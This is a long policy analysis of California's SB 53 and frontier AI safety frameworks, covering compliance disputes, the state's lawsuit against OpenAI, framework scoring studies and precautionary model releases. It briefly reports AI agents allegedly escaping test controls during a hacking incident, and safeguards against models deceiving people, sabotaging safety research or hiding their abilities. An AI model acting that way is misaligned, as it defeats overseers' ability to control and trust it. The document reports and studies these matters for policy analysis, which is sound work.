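The first public allegation that a company had broken its framework under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. In the model's system card, OpenAI said this was its first launch treated as High in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but said it was activating the associated safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that these included safety training, automated monitoring and a trusted access programme for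 advanced capabilities.

According to another article in Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework requires special protections for models with High cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these protections.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra protections were needed only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, meaning it could work on its own for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the system card.

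Whether OpenAI complied therefore depends on whether it clarified its promise or changed it. OpenAI complied if the framework always had the narrower meaning. But if the framework required the protections for every model treated as High, a sentence in a system card could not remove that duty for a model released the same day. OpenAI would first have had to amend the framework, and it would have had to publish a justification by 7 March.

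SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an unclear framework. Its exception for misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith doesn't cover the duty to follow the framework. Courts must read the statute itself liberally, which favours the Midas Project, but they are usually reluctant to punish a company under a rule it could reasonably have understood differently, which favours OpenAI. A judge might also question whether a company should benefit from ambiguity in a sentence it wrote. The Midas Project can't sue under the Act, so the question will stay open unless the Attorney General brings a case.

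### Whether liability rewards vague promises

The episode supports a common criticism of SB 53, that companies will take care to promise little if they can be fined for breaking their promises. If OpenAI's framework had plainly required the protections for every model treated as High, the company could not have defended itself by pointing to the wording. Lawyers who review the next framework therefore have a reason to avoid such clear commitments.

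The fines may not have much effect on how companies write their frameworks, though. Companies rarely defined an acceptable level of risk even when nobody could fine them for breaking a framework, and a $1 million maximum is small for a company with billions in revenue. Its lawyers probably worry more about how a public finding would hurt the company in other lawsuits.

Vague wording also helps a company under general consumer law. American courts often treat a claim such as "we take safety seriously" as puffery, which no reasonable customer would rely on, but they can check a claim that staff monitor every test. Even without a framework law, a company would have a legal reason to avoid claims that can be checked.

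Using two documents may be the more important response to liability. A company can put ambitious promises in the document it can change freely and more cautious ones in the document that binds it. Readers may still benefit, because some companies would not publish the ambitious promises at all if breaking them could lead to a fine. But a reader who finds a strong commitment on a company's website has to check which document it comes from before relying on it.

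Repealing the duty to comply would not make companies' promises firmer. Minimum standards would do more, because a company could not avoid them through the wording of its framework.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the same two grounds.

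California could still invoke SB 53 through the Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. The state can base an "unlawful" claim on a breach of almost any other statute. But California would find it awkward to claim that OpenAI should have reported the break-in, because an official at the state's own Office of Emergency Services had told legislators that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold.

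The state uses OpenAI's assurances as evidence against it. It alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight, but left out or removed safeguards from experimental models and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. Under SB 53, the state would have to show that those policies were part of the binding framework, but under the Unfair Competition Law it can argue that the public was likely to be misled, whatever the policies' status.

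In its nuisance claim, California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. This claim doesn't depend on the company having made a promise, so if it succeeds, a company that never published a framework could be liable for the same conduct.

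The older laws also offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. The state wants injunctions that would change how OpenAI works, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. That penalty is much smaller than SB 53's, but courts applying the older law sometimes count violations by the number of people a company reached. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under that law and a related one for misleading marketing of surgical mesh. The rate was $1,250 per violation, and the courts had counted roughly 240,000 violations.

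OpenAI rejects the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident. No court has ruled on the allegations.

*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, its own blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, it shows the value of the European rule that makes an incomplete answer punishable in itself. California sued four months after the break-in ended on 13 July, still complaining that it lacked basic facts.

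States without a frontier AI law have used general law too. A coalition of attorneys general told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a letter that the company may have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes (City & State Pennsylvania, 2026). On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena to the company (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). These laws can be used against a company only after something has gone wrong or someone has been misled, and none of them would make a developer write down its thresholds in advance.

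### Employees who report a breach

Most breaches of a framework would be visible only to staff, so SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A frontier developer of any size may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting that the company has violated the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the report is true.

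If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The court can order a temporary halt to the retaliation, and that order stays in force while the company appeals. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the person who made the report monthly updates, and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter, except for any officer or director accused in the report. The statute requires only large developers to run a channel, although the National Law Review's summary says all frontier developers must.

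The main gap is that only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents count as covered. A member of Cedar's safety team qualifies, but an engineer who builds features for customers probably doesn't, even if she sees the 86% result.

She has some protection under an older section of California's Labor Code, which covers any employee who tells the government about a suspected violation of law. That would help her if Cedar had released the model in breach of its 90% promise. If Cedar had first lowered the target to 85%, the release would have broken no law, and she could report only that she thought it was dangerous. SB 53 protects such reports only from covered employees, and she isn't one.

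Contractors and former employees are not covered either. In July 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as protecting employees and contractors, but its September analysis mentioned only employees. This matters because AI companies use many contractors, including for testing, and because people often feel free to speak only after they leave.

SB 53 also limits its protection to employees who report to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators. Two of the employees OpenAI dismissed in 2026 believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with evaluators, and SB 53 would not obviously protect such conversations.

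Other laws are broader. New York's general whistleblower statute has covered former employees and independent contractors since 2022. The EU's Whistleblower Directive also covers both, and since August 2026 it has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. However, the directive works through member states' national laws, so it may not help an employee in San Francisco much.

### The November proposals in California

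California may soon replace much of this. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state officials to convene experts on how to strengthen the law. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reported that one idea under consideration was to have independent third parties write the companies' safety plans. The resulting November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, instead proposes that the state set baseline standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

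The governor's announcement says that the standards would apply to all AI companies. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu Agency, describes them as duties for major developers of advanced models. The narrower scope would fit better with the state's existing laws, but the legislature would have to decide which companies to cover.

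Under the proposals, a company that rewrote its framework could no longer go below the state's minimum standards. Independent organisations licensed by the state would turn those standards into tests and send regulators their unredacted findings. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and supports the plan, adds that companies would have to prove that they comply. If a company could not, a court could stop it from developing its models further until it did. At present, the Attorney General has to find a breach and then prove it.

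One proposal, as UA.News describes it, would let officials order a model shut down if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it in the meantime. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate the incident.

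An order to stop is much better suited to an emergency than a lawsuit that begins four months later. However, a mistaken order could cut off hospitals, banks and other customers that depend on the model. The court review and the rule on least restrictive measures are meant to limit that harm, but the state would need staff who could judge the evidence within hours.

Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) also lists recommendations to shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Wiblin reports that developers would disclose this every quarter, that the state could cap the share of computing power used this way if it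 judged the risk unacceptable, and that companies would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone.

The recommendations are not binding. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Wiblin notes that when Becerra welcomed the report, he mentioned standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority, but not the cap on automated research.

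The timing depends on how the legislature acts:

| Route | Votes needed | When the law would take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill passed in 2027 | Simple majority | January 2028 |
| Urgency measure | Two-thirds of both houses | The day the governor signs it |
| Special session called by the governor | Simple majority | About three months after the session ends |

Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, so they could pass an urgency measure, but a few of them could demand weaker rules in return for their votes. Companies could also sue. Wiblin expects them to argue that the rules compel speech, that California is regulating conduct outside its borders, and that the shutdown power denies them due process. The due process argument would probably be strongest if the state ordered a shutdown before hearing from the company, which is also when an order would be most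 useful.

### Federal override

Congress could displace the state laws, and SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

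Wiblin reports hearing in Washington that Congress is very unlikely to override the states before the new members arrive in January. He thinks the votes will be hard to find after that too, because so many voters have turned against AI. He wants the states to act, so he has an interest in that forecast, but the Senate's vote in 2025 makes it plausible. Congress has also not passed the bipartisan bills that would regulate frontier developers nationally.

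A federal law could set minimum requirements and let states demand more, or it could bar them from doing so. A federal copy of SB 53 that barred stricter state rules would stop the Illinois audits before they began and block most of the November proposals. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's new plan or to treat it as a minimum. Anthropic has called for a national transparency standard since before SB 53 took effect, arguing that the rules should be consistent across the country.

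Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues against making SB 53, California's 2025 law, the national rule. The advocacy group wants a federal law that forbids releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks and lets agencies set minimum safety standards. It also objects that SB 53 relies on the legislature for updates. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can revise a definition fairly easily. Congress might take a decade, and if federal law barred stricter state rules, the states would have to wait for it.

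SB 53 already has a narrower exception. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. Suppose Cedar promises in its framework to screen every request to its model, then signs a contract with the Defense Department that requires a version without screening. Cedar could supply that version without breaking California law, and without any action by Congress or a court.

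## What companies' published frameworks commit them to

Most published frameworks commit a company to testing its models for a short list of dangers and having senior staff consider the results before release. They rarely commit it to a measurable limit on risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) compares the frameworks of twelve companies with the way industries such as aviation manage risk. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

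### How SaferAI scored twelve companies

The study comes from SaferAI, the organisation that Siméon Campos founded, and it measures companies against the risk management framework that he and his colleagues proposed. It has 65 weighted criteria under four headings, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers, including ones that nobody has listed yet, and works out how they could lead to harm.
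- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company accepts and which test results call for which safeguards.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves and the checks that they keep working.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who checks.

A company scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. It gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% if the framework gives decent information but leaves important gaps, and 100% if the treatment is exemplary. Firm promises ("we will") score higher than optional ones ("we may consider").

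One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept in each area. The company can state this in words, for example by describing a scenario it must prevent. Meta scored 75% because it listed outcomes to prevent for each type of risk, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI scored 50%. It gave a figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but set no limit for loss of control. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

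Meta's 75% raised its total only slightly. It scored only 10% on a related criterion that requires a probability as well as a severity, and almost no company scored anything for explaining how it had chosen its limit. Meta therefore scored 22% for risk tolerance as a whole. Its scores under the four headings were 23%, 27%, 20% and 15%, an average of 21%.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
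|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
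| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best of all twelve combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

The last row describes a hypothetical company that adopts the highest-scoring published commitment on every criterion. It would score three times the median. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best commitment came from a company outside the five that the study treats as leading in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta).

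Governance has the widest gap between the median and the combined best, at 55 percentage points. The imaginary company would combine Anthropic's risk officer, G42's management risk committee and yearly outside audits, and OpenAI's or Naver's board committee. Few companies have more than one of these measures. Eight of the twelve scored 0% for having an executive risk officer, and seven scored 0% for internal audit.

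The gap is 33 points for treatment, 31 for identification and 22 for analysis and evaluation, where the combined best is only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from banking or nuclear power, but that good ways to measure risk from frontier AI may not exist yet. This seems right, because a company can appoint a risk officer within months, but nobody knows how to calculate the yearly chance that a model will help someone release a pathogen.

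That excuse doesn't apply to every missing number. A company could measure today whether its safeguards deny help to 90% of simulated attackers, as the invented developer Cedar promises. Yet none of the twelve companies scored above 10% for stating a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, or for a process to find kinds of risk not already on its list. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

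### Wording that leaves decisions open

Companies hedge most on whether they will stop if their safeguards fall short. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI shared the highest score for this promise, 50%, though their wording differs a lot. OpenAI said it would "halt further development" of a model at its Critical level. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". These two promises' equal scores are hard to explain, since optional language is supposed to earn less credit under the study's rules.

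Meta's threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios, such as a fully automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network. If a rival had already released a model that could do this, Meta could argue that its own equally capable model fell below the threshold because it did not uniquely enable the attack. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure their risk against each other's, one company's lower standards can lead the others to lower theirs. They also report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes the opposing view that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

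Companies also put off describing the safeguards they would need for more dangerous models. OpenAI detailed security measures for models at the High level but not at the Critical level. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" to models at its highest level of misalignment risk. The companies are being honest about unsolved problems, but outsiders can't judge whether a company is prepared until a dangerous model exists.

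None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, and all scored 0% on that criterion. Such a promise would have mattered in November 2026, when METR published its study of Anthropic's research only after the company had redacted much of the most informative evidence.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better for helping companies learn than for helping outsiders hold them to account. Loose wording suits learning, since a company that is still learning needs room to change its methods, and some people argue that rigid commitments distort how a company assesses risk. California's SB 53, however, uses the frameworks for accountability by making a company liable for breaking its own.

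### How far to trust the scores

The scores measure what companies promise, not how well they manage risk. A company could earn full marks for clear thresholds that are far too high to catch a dangerous model. The study can also underrate a company that manages risk well without publishing its plans, or overrate one that publishes good plans and ignores them. The study accepts this limitation on the grounds that companies should document these practices publicly.

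Scoring also involves judgement, such as whether a paragraph addresses a subject "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%). Two researchers checked all 780 scores for consistency, and the authors published their reasons for each one. Even so, the one-point difference between Meta and Google DeepMind means very little.

G42's third place also calls for some caution. SaferAI, which designed the test, helped to write G42's framework, as the study discloses. G42 also isn't among the five companies that the study counts as leading in capability. Companies outside that group may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they are less likely to have to act on them.

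The paper calls its standard aspirational and says that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that it does a third of what safety requires.

The scores are also based on earlier documents. For Anthropic, the study used the May 2025 policy, not the February 2026 rewrite. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

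### Why other raters disagree

The index, also from July 2026, grades nine companies on their wider safety record. It uses evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, including survey answers from five of the companies. Seven experts gave letter grades in six areas, including safety frameworks.

| Company | SaferAI's score (2025 texts) | Future of Life Institute's grade for frameworks (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
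| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | No framework to score | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework to score | D- |
| DeepSeek | No framework to score | F |
| Mistral AI | No framework to score | F |

Both ratings rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest, but they differ on Google DeepMind and Meta. The difference is much larger with a third rating, AI Lab Watch, which gave Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that their rating counts only the framework's text, while others also count things such as safety research and model cards. Meta did well in their rating because it committed more explicitly to modelling threats and monitoring models after release.

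That explains the overall rankings better than the grades for frameworks, because the Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI. The framework grades more likely differ because each reviewer could decide which indicators mattered most. The reviewers also had newer documents. They praised Google DeepMind for matching its security to the levels in RAND's report, and criticised Meta for not disclosing thresholds and for weak coverage of chemical and biological risks.

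Another difference is that reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba some credit for having dedicated safety teams, even though neither company has published a framework. SaferAI would have had nothing to score for either company, because it rates the frameworks themselves.

Even within the index, a company's assessment depends on whether reviewers are grading what it has promised or what it does. Anthropic gets credit in the section on frameworks for committing to outside reviews, but a reviewer in the section on testing complains that it has "no independent audit". Both could be true in June 2026, four months before METR's team began work inside the company.

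SaferAI's scores are easier to check because it publishes the reasoning behind each one, while the Future of Life Institute averages its reviewers' grades and keeps the individual grades confidential. The institute is also an advocacy group, and its overall index includes an indicator for whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. This indicator reflects a company's view on policy rather than how it manages risk, but it doesn't affect the grades for frameworks.

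METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the twelve published policies without scoring them and can leave a more favourable impression than SaferAI's scores. One of the nine elements it describes is a timetable for evaluations, yet seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on SaferAI's criterion for how often they test, which calls for a regular schedule. Anthropic got full marks for setting intervals in both time and computing power, and Naver got 90% for promising to test every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. A company that promises to test only before release has a timetable of a kind, but its tests would miss any improvement in the model after release.

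METR also notes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use and do not focus solely on catastrophes. Cohere ranks last partly because its framework was written for a different purpose. The company rejects some catastrophic risks, including self-replication, because it considers research into their likelihood still immature.

### What the Code changed in two companies' texts

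xAI published a revised framework on 20 August 2025 and Google DeepMind did so on 22 September, shortly after the AI Act's duties for new models took effect on 2 August. Google had signed the whole Code of Practice, and xAI had signed its safety chapter. Newsom had not yet signed SB 53, so the timing of the revisions can mainly be compared with European law.

| Subject | Company | February 2025 | August or September 2025 |
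|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | xAI | Outside testers will test its safeguards | It "may" give vetted testers unredacted versions of its publications |
| Incident response | xAI | Notify law enforcement immediately | "May notify" law enforcement |
| Governance | Google DeepMind | Names three internal councils | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |
| Monitoring after release | Google DeepMind | New tests and threat models will lead to an updated safety case | The safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
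| Threshold for automated research | Google DeepMind | Substantial acceleration, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
| Internal use | Google DeepMind | Safety-case reviews for external releases | Reviews also cover large-scale internal use of models that can do advanced AI research |

Only the last row shows a stronger commitment. Google DeepMind's revision also added harmful manipulation to the subjects it covers, but made several commitments less precise.

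The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that companies write more cautiously once a regulator can hold them to what they write. The companies may instead have learned that their earlier wording was impractical, or they may have changed only the public description of what they do. Stelling and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right because neither company clearly justified the weaker wording. Signatories of the Code also send the AI Office an unredacted framework, which could contain detail that the public version lacks.

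SB 53 now requires a large frontier developer that materially weakens its binding framework to explain why within 30 days, which would make such changes easier to judge.

The Code has had less visible effect on thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared five companies' frameworks with the Code's requirement for clear and measurable thresholds and found that Anthropic, for example, described acceptable risk only qualitatively. In June 2026, reviewers for the institute still found that the published thresholds were rarely quantitative.

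They found similar gaps in governance. It was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives, and xAI's framework named no advisory, audit or oversight body. Both companies may have told the AI Office who fills the roles that the Code describes, but the public can't see that information.

### What SB 53 changed at Anthropic

Anthropic's documents give a better view of California's law, because readers can compare its compliance framework for SB 53 with its voluntary policy.

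In its voluntary policy of May 2025, Anthropic promised to develop incident response procedures for situations that might require it to pause training or restrict access to a model. According to Anthropic, its later compliance framework describes how it responds to safety incidents. The company can be fined for not following that framework.

The parts of the compliance framework most relevant to internal use cover sabotage by AI and loss of control, which can arise while a company uses a model for its own work. The 2025 voluntary policy already covered automated AI research, but the company had not yet developed detailed safeguards for its most capable future models.

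The main improvement in outside evaluation came in Anthropic's voluntary policy. In May 2025, Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". By June 2026, its policy also provided for outside reviews of its risk reports, according to the Future of Life Institute. METR's review of the August report went well beyond a procedural check, and SB 53 would not have required that review.

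Anthropic's governance changed little when the law took effect. The company already had a Responsible Scaling Officer and a way for staff to report breaches anonymously, and it says that much of its compliance framework "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years".

Stelling and colleagues knew of both documents when they scored Anthropic. They chose the 2025 voluntary policy because they judged it more comprehensive than the legally enforceable document.

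The law has also not stopped companies from weakening their promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

### Companies without a framework

SB 53 doesn't seem to have led any of the nine companies in the index to publish a framework for the first time. The five that had a framework in June 2026 all had one before the law took effect, and DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral AI still had none.

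This doesn't show that the four were breaking the law. Some of them may not have trained a model large enough to be covered by SB 53. Mistral has signed the Code, which doesn't require signatories to publish their full frameworks, so Mistral could have one that only the AI Office has read.

So far, the laws have mainly changed the frameworks of companies that were already writing them. The laws improve on voluntary publication by preventing these companies from withdrawing their frameworks altogether.

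### Whether companies kept earlier promises

Studies of earlier commitments show how companies behaved without the threat of fines. In 2023, before its first AI safety summit, the British government published a list of good practices and asked leading companies to describe their policies. *AI Safety Policies*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, scored the answers, giving Google DeepMind 75% and Meta 48%. Google DeepMind lost marks because it was still preparing its policy on managing the risks of more capable models. It published that policy in May 2024.

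The Leverhulme Centre gave the company 75% after comparing its answers with a government list of practices. SaferAI gave it 20% after comparing a single document with the standards of much older industries. Because the two assessments measured different things, the lower figure does not show a decline. Neither tested whether the company did what it had written.

Beginning in July 2023, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including to test their models before release and protect unreleased model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half.

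The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. These scores probably understate what the companies did, since companies have good reasons not to publish security details. But they also mean the public had almost no evidence that most of the companies had kept that promise.

Compliance with the Seoul commitments is easier to check, because each signatory had to publish a framework by a set date. Mistral AI and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not done so in June 2026, about sixteen months after the deadline. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) found that implementation could be mixed among the companies that did publish one.

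xAI provides an example of poor implementation. According to Stelling and colleagues, it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, despite having committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Grok 4 also exceeded the thresholds for cyberattacks in xAI's draft framework. When xAI published the final version the next month, it had removed those thresholds.

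## Whether frameworks have changed training and release decisions

Safety frameworks have changed the safeguards companies apply to some of their most capable models. In August 2026, OpenAI's framework also probably delayed part of the work on one model for a few weeks. There is much less evidence that a framework has kept a model off the market for long. Most pauses in 2026 followed accidents, and OpenAI did not mention any law in its main announcements about its August pauses.

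### What would count as evidence

A framework has affected a decision if the decision had a downside for the company, the framework called for it in advance, and the company would probably not have made it otherwise. The first condition matters because a company doesn't need a framework to make a decision that has no downside. The second matters because a company could write a rule to fit a decision it has already made. The third is the hardest to check because it requires judging what the company would have done without the framework.

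Suppose Cedar, the invented developer, finds that jailbreaks get past the screening on its new model, and delays the release by six weeks until the screening meets the target in its framework. Newspapers would report a six-week delay, but the framework would account for only four of those weeks, because Cedar's largest customers would have refused the model without a basic repair that takes two weeks. If Cedar had started work on the screening six weeks earlier because it knew the target was coming, it would have launched on time and outsiders would have seen no effect.

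Frameworks are supposed to make companies prepare early, so a lack of delays doesn't prove that they have no effect. Safeguards take money, staff time and computing power even when the launch date doesn't change.

### The precautionary releases of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections it had not applied to any earlier model. Its policy required them for a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models. It added classifiers, smaller models that block requests and answers about such weapons, and more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights.

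Anthropic's researchers reported in a January 2025 paper that running the model with an earlier version of the classifiers took 23.7% more computing power and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. So the decision had drawbacks, and the policy had called for it in advance.

The best clue to what Anthropic would have done without the policy is Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that it released on the same day as Claude Opus 4 but without the extra protections. Both models had the same maker, customers and competitors, so a general mood of caution would have affected both. They differed in how much danger the tests could rule out. A company with no framework might also guard its stronger model more closely, but few of the other cases offer a comparison this close.

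The same release shows how a company can relax a requirement it might struggle to meet. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for this level. The company no longer had to defend the weights against "sophisticated insiders", meaning staff who have, or can easily obtain, lasting access to the systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, pointed out the change after the launch.

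Anthropic changed the security standard, and outsiders can't tell whether it had met the old one. If it had fallen short, the unamended policy would have required it to improve its defences or hold the model back. Anthropic might also have concluded that no company could stop such insiders at a reasonable cost. That would be a good reason to amend the standard, although the timing would still be poor.

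OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent and, as a precaution, rated it High for biological and chemical risk. The rating led OpenAI to add refusal training and monitor conversations about biology. OpenAI had outlined plans for such safeguards in June, as its models approached the threshold, so it was not reacting to a sudden event. In one respect, this is weaker evidence of a framework's influence than Opus 4, because Anthropic had taken the same step two months earlier and OpenAI may have wanted to match it.

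The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that multiple companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Failing to rule out a danger has thus become enough reason to add safeguards, though developers still released Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent to customers despite that uncertainty.

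### Safety reports that came late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card on 16 April. Google said it considered the release experimental, though the public could already use the model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published its model card six weeks later, on 20 August.

Publishing a model card is much easier than holding back a model, so a company that breaks a commitment to publish one gives outsiders a reason to doubt that it would keep a commitment to hold back a model. Google's delay affected what the public knew, but it does not show how the company decided to release the model. The card reported tests for dangerous abilities, and the results might have justified the release at the time.

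Grok 4 bears more directly on release decisions, because it exceeded the cyberattack thresholds in xAI's draft framework and stayed on sale. The draft, from February 2025, can fairly be read as covering only future models that xAI was not yet developing, but a company that limits its thresholds in this way can postpone them indefinitely. xAI also removed the thresholds from the final version, which makes it hard to believe that they had influenced the release.

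### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the general public, which it said was mainly because of the model's skill at hacking. It gave access to selected organisations, including large technology companies and maintainers of widely used software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model.

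The restriction was costly because Anthropic gave up sales of its best model to most of its customers. But the company said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this, and the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the case does not meet the requirement that the framework called for the decision in advance. A shortage of computing power to serve a large model would also have been a reason to limit access, though Anthropic didn't cite one.

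The episode is better evidence that Anthropic will sometimes restrict a model on its own judgement than that its voluntary policy makes it do so. Frameworks may still deserve some credit. A company that has spent years testing models for dangerous abilities has the staff and habits to notice a new one, and Anthropic's separate compliance framework for California does cover cyberattacks. But a company could have this general practice of risk management without publishing a threshold.

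### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra comes closest to passing the whole test. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has required safeguards while a model at the Critical level is being developed, whether or not the company plans to release it. On 6 August 2026, after several days of internal evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level for cyberattacks.

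As OpenAI announced the next day, it paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring Astra's reasoning and actions wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold while staff moved work to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment.

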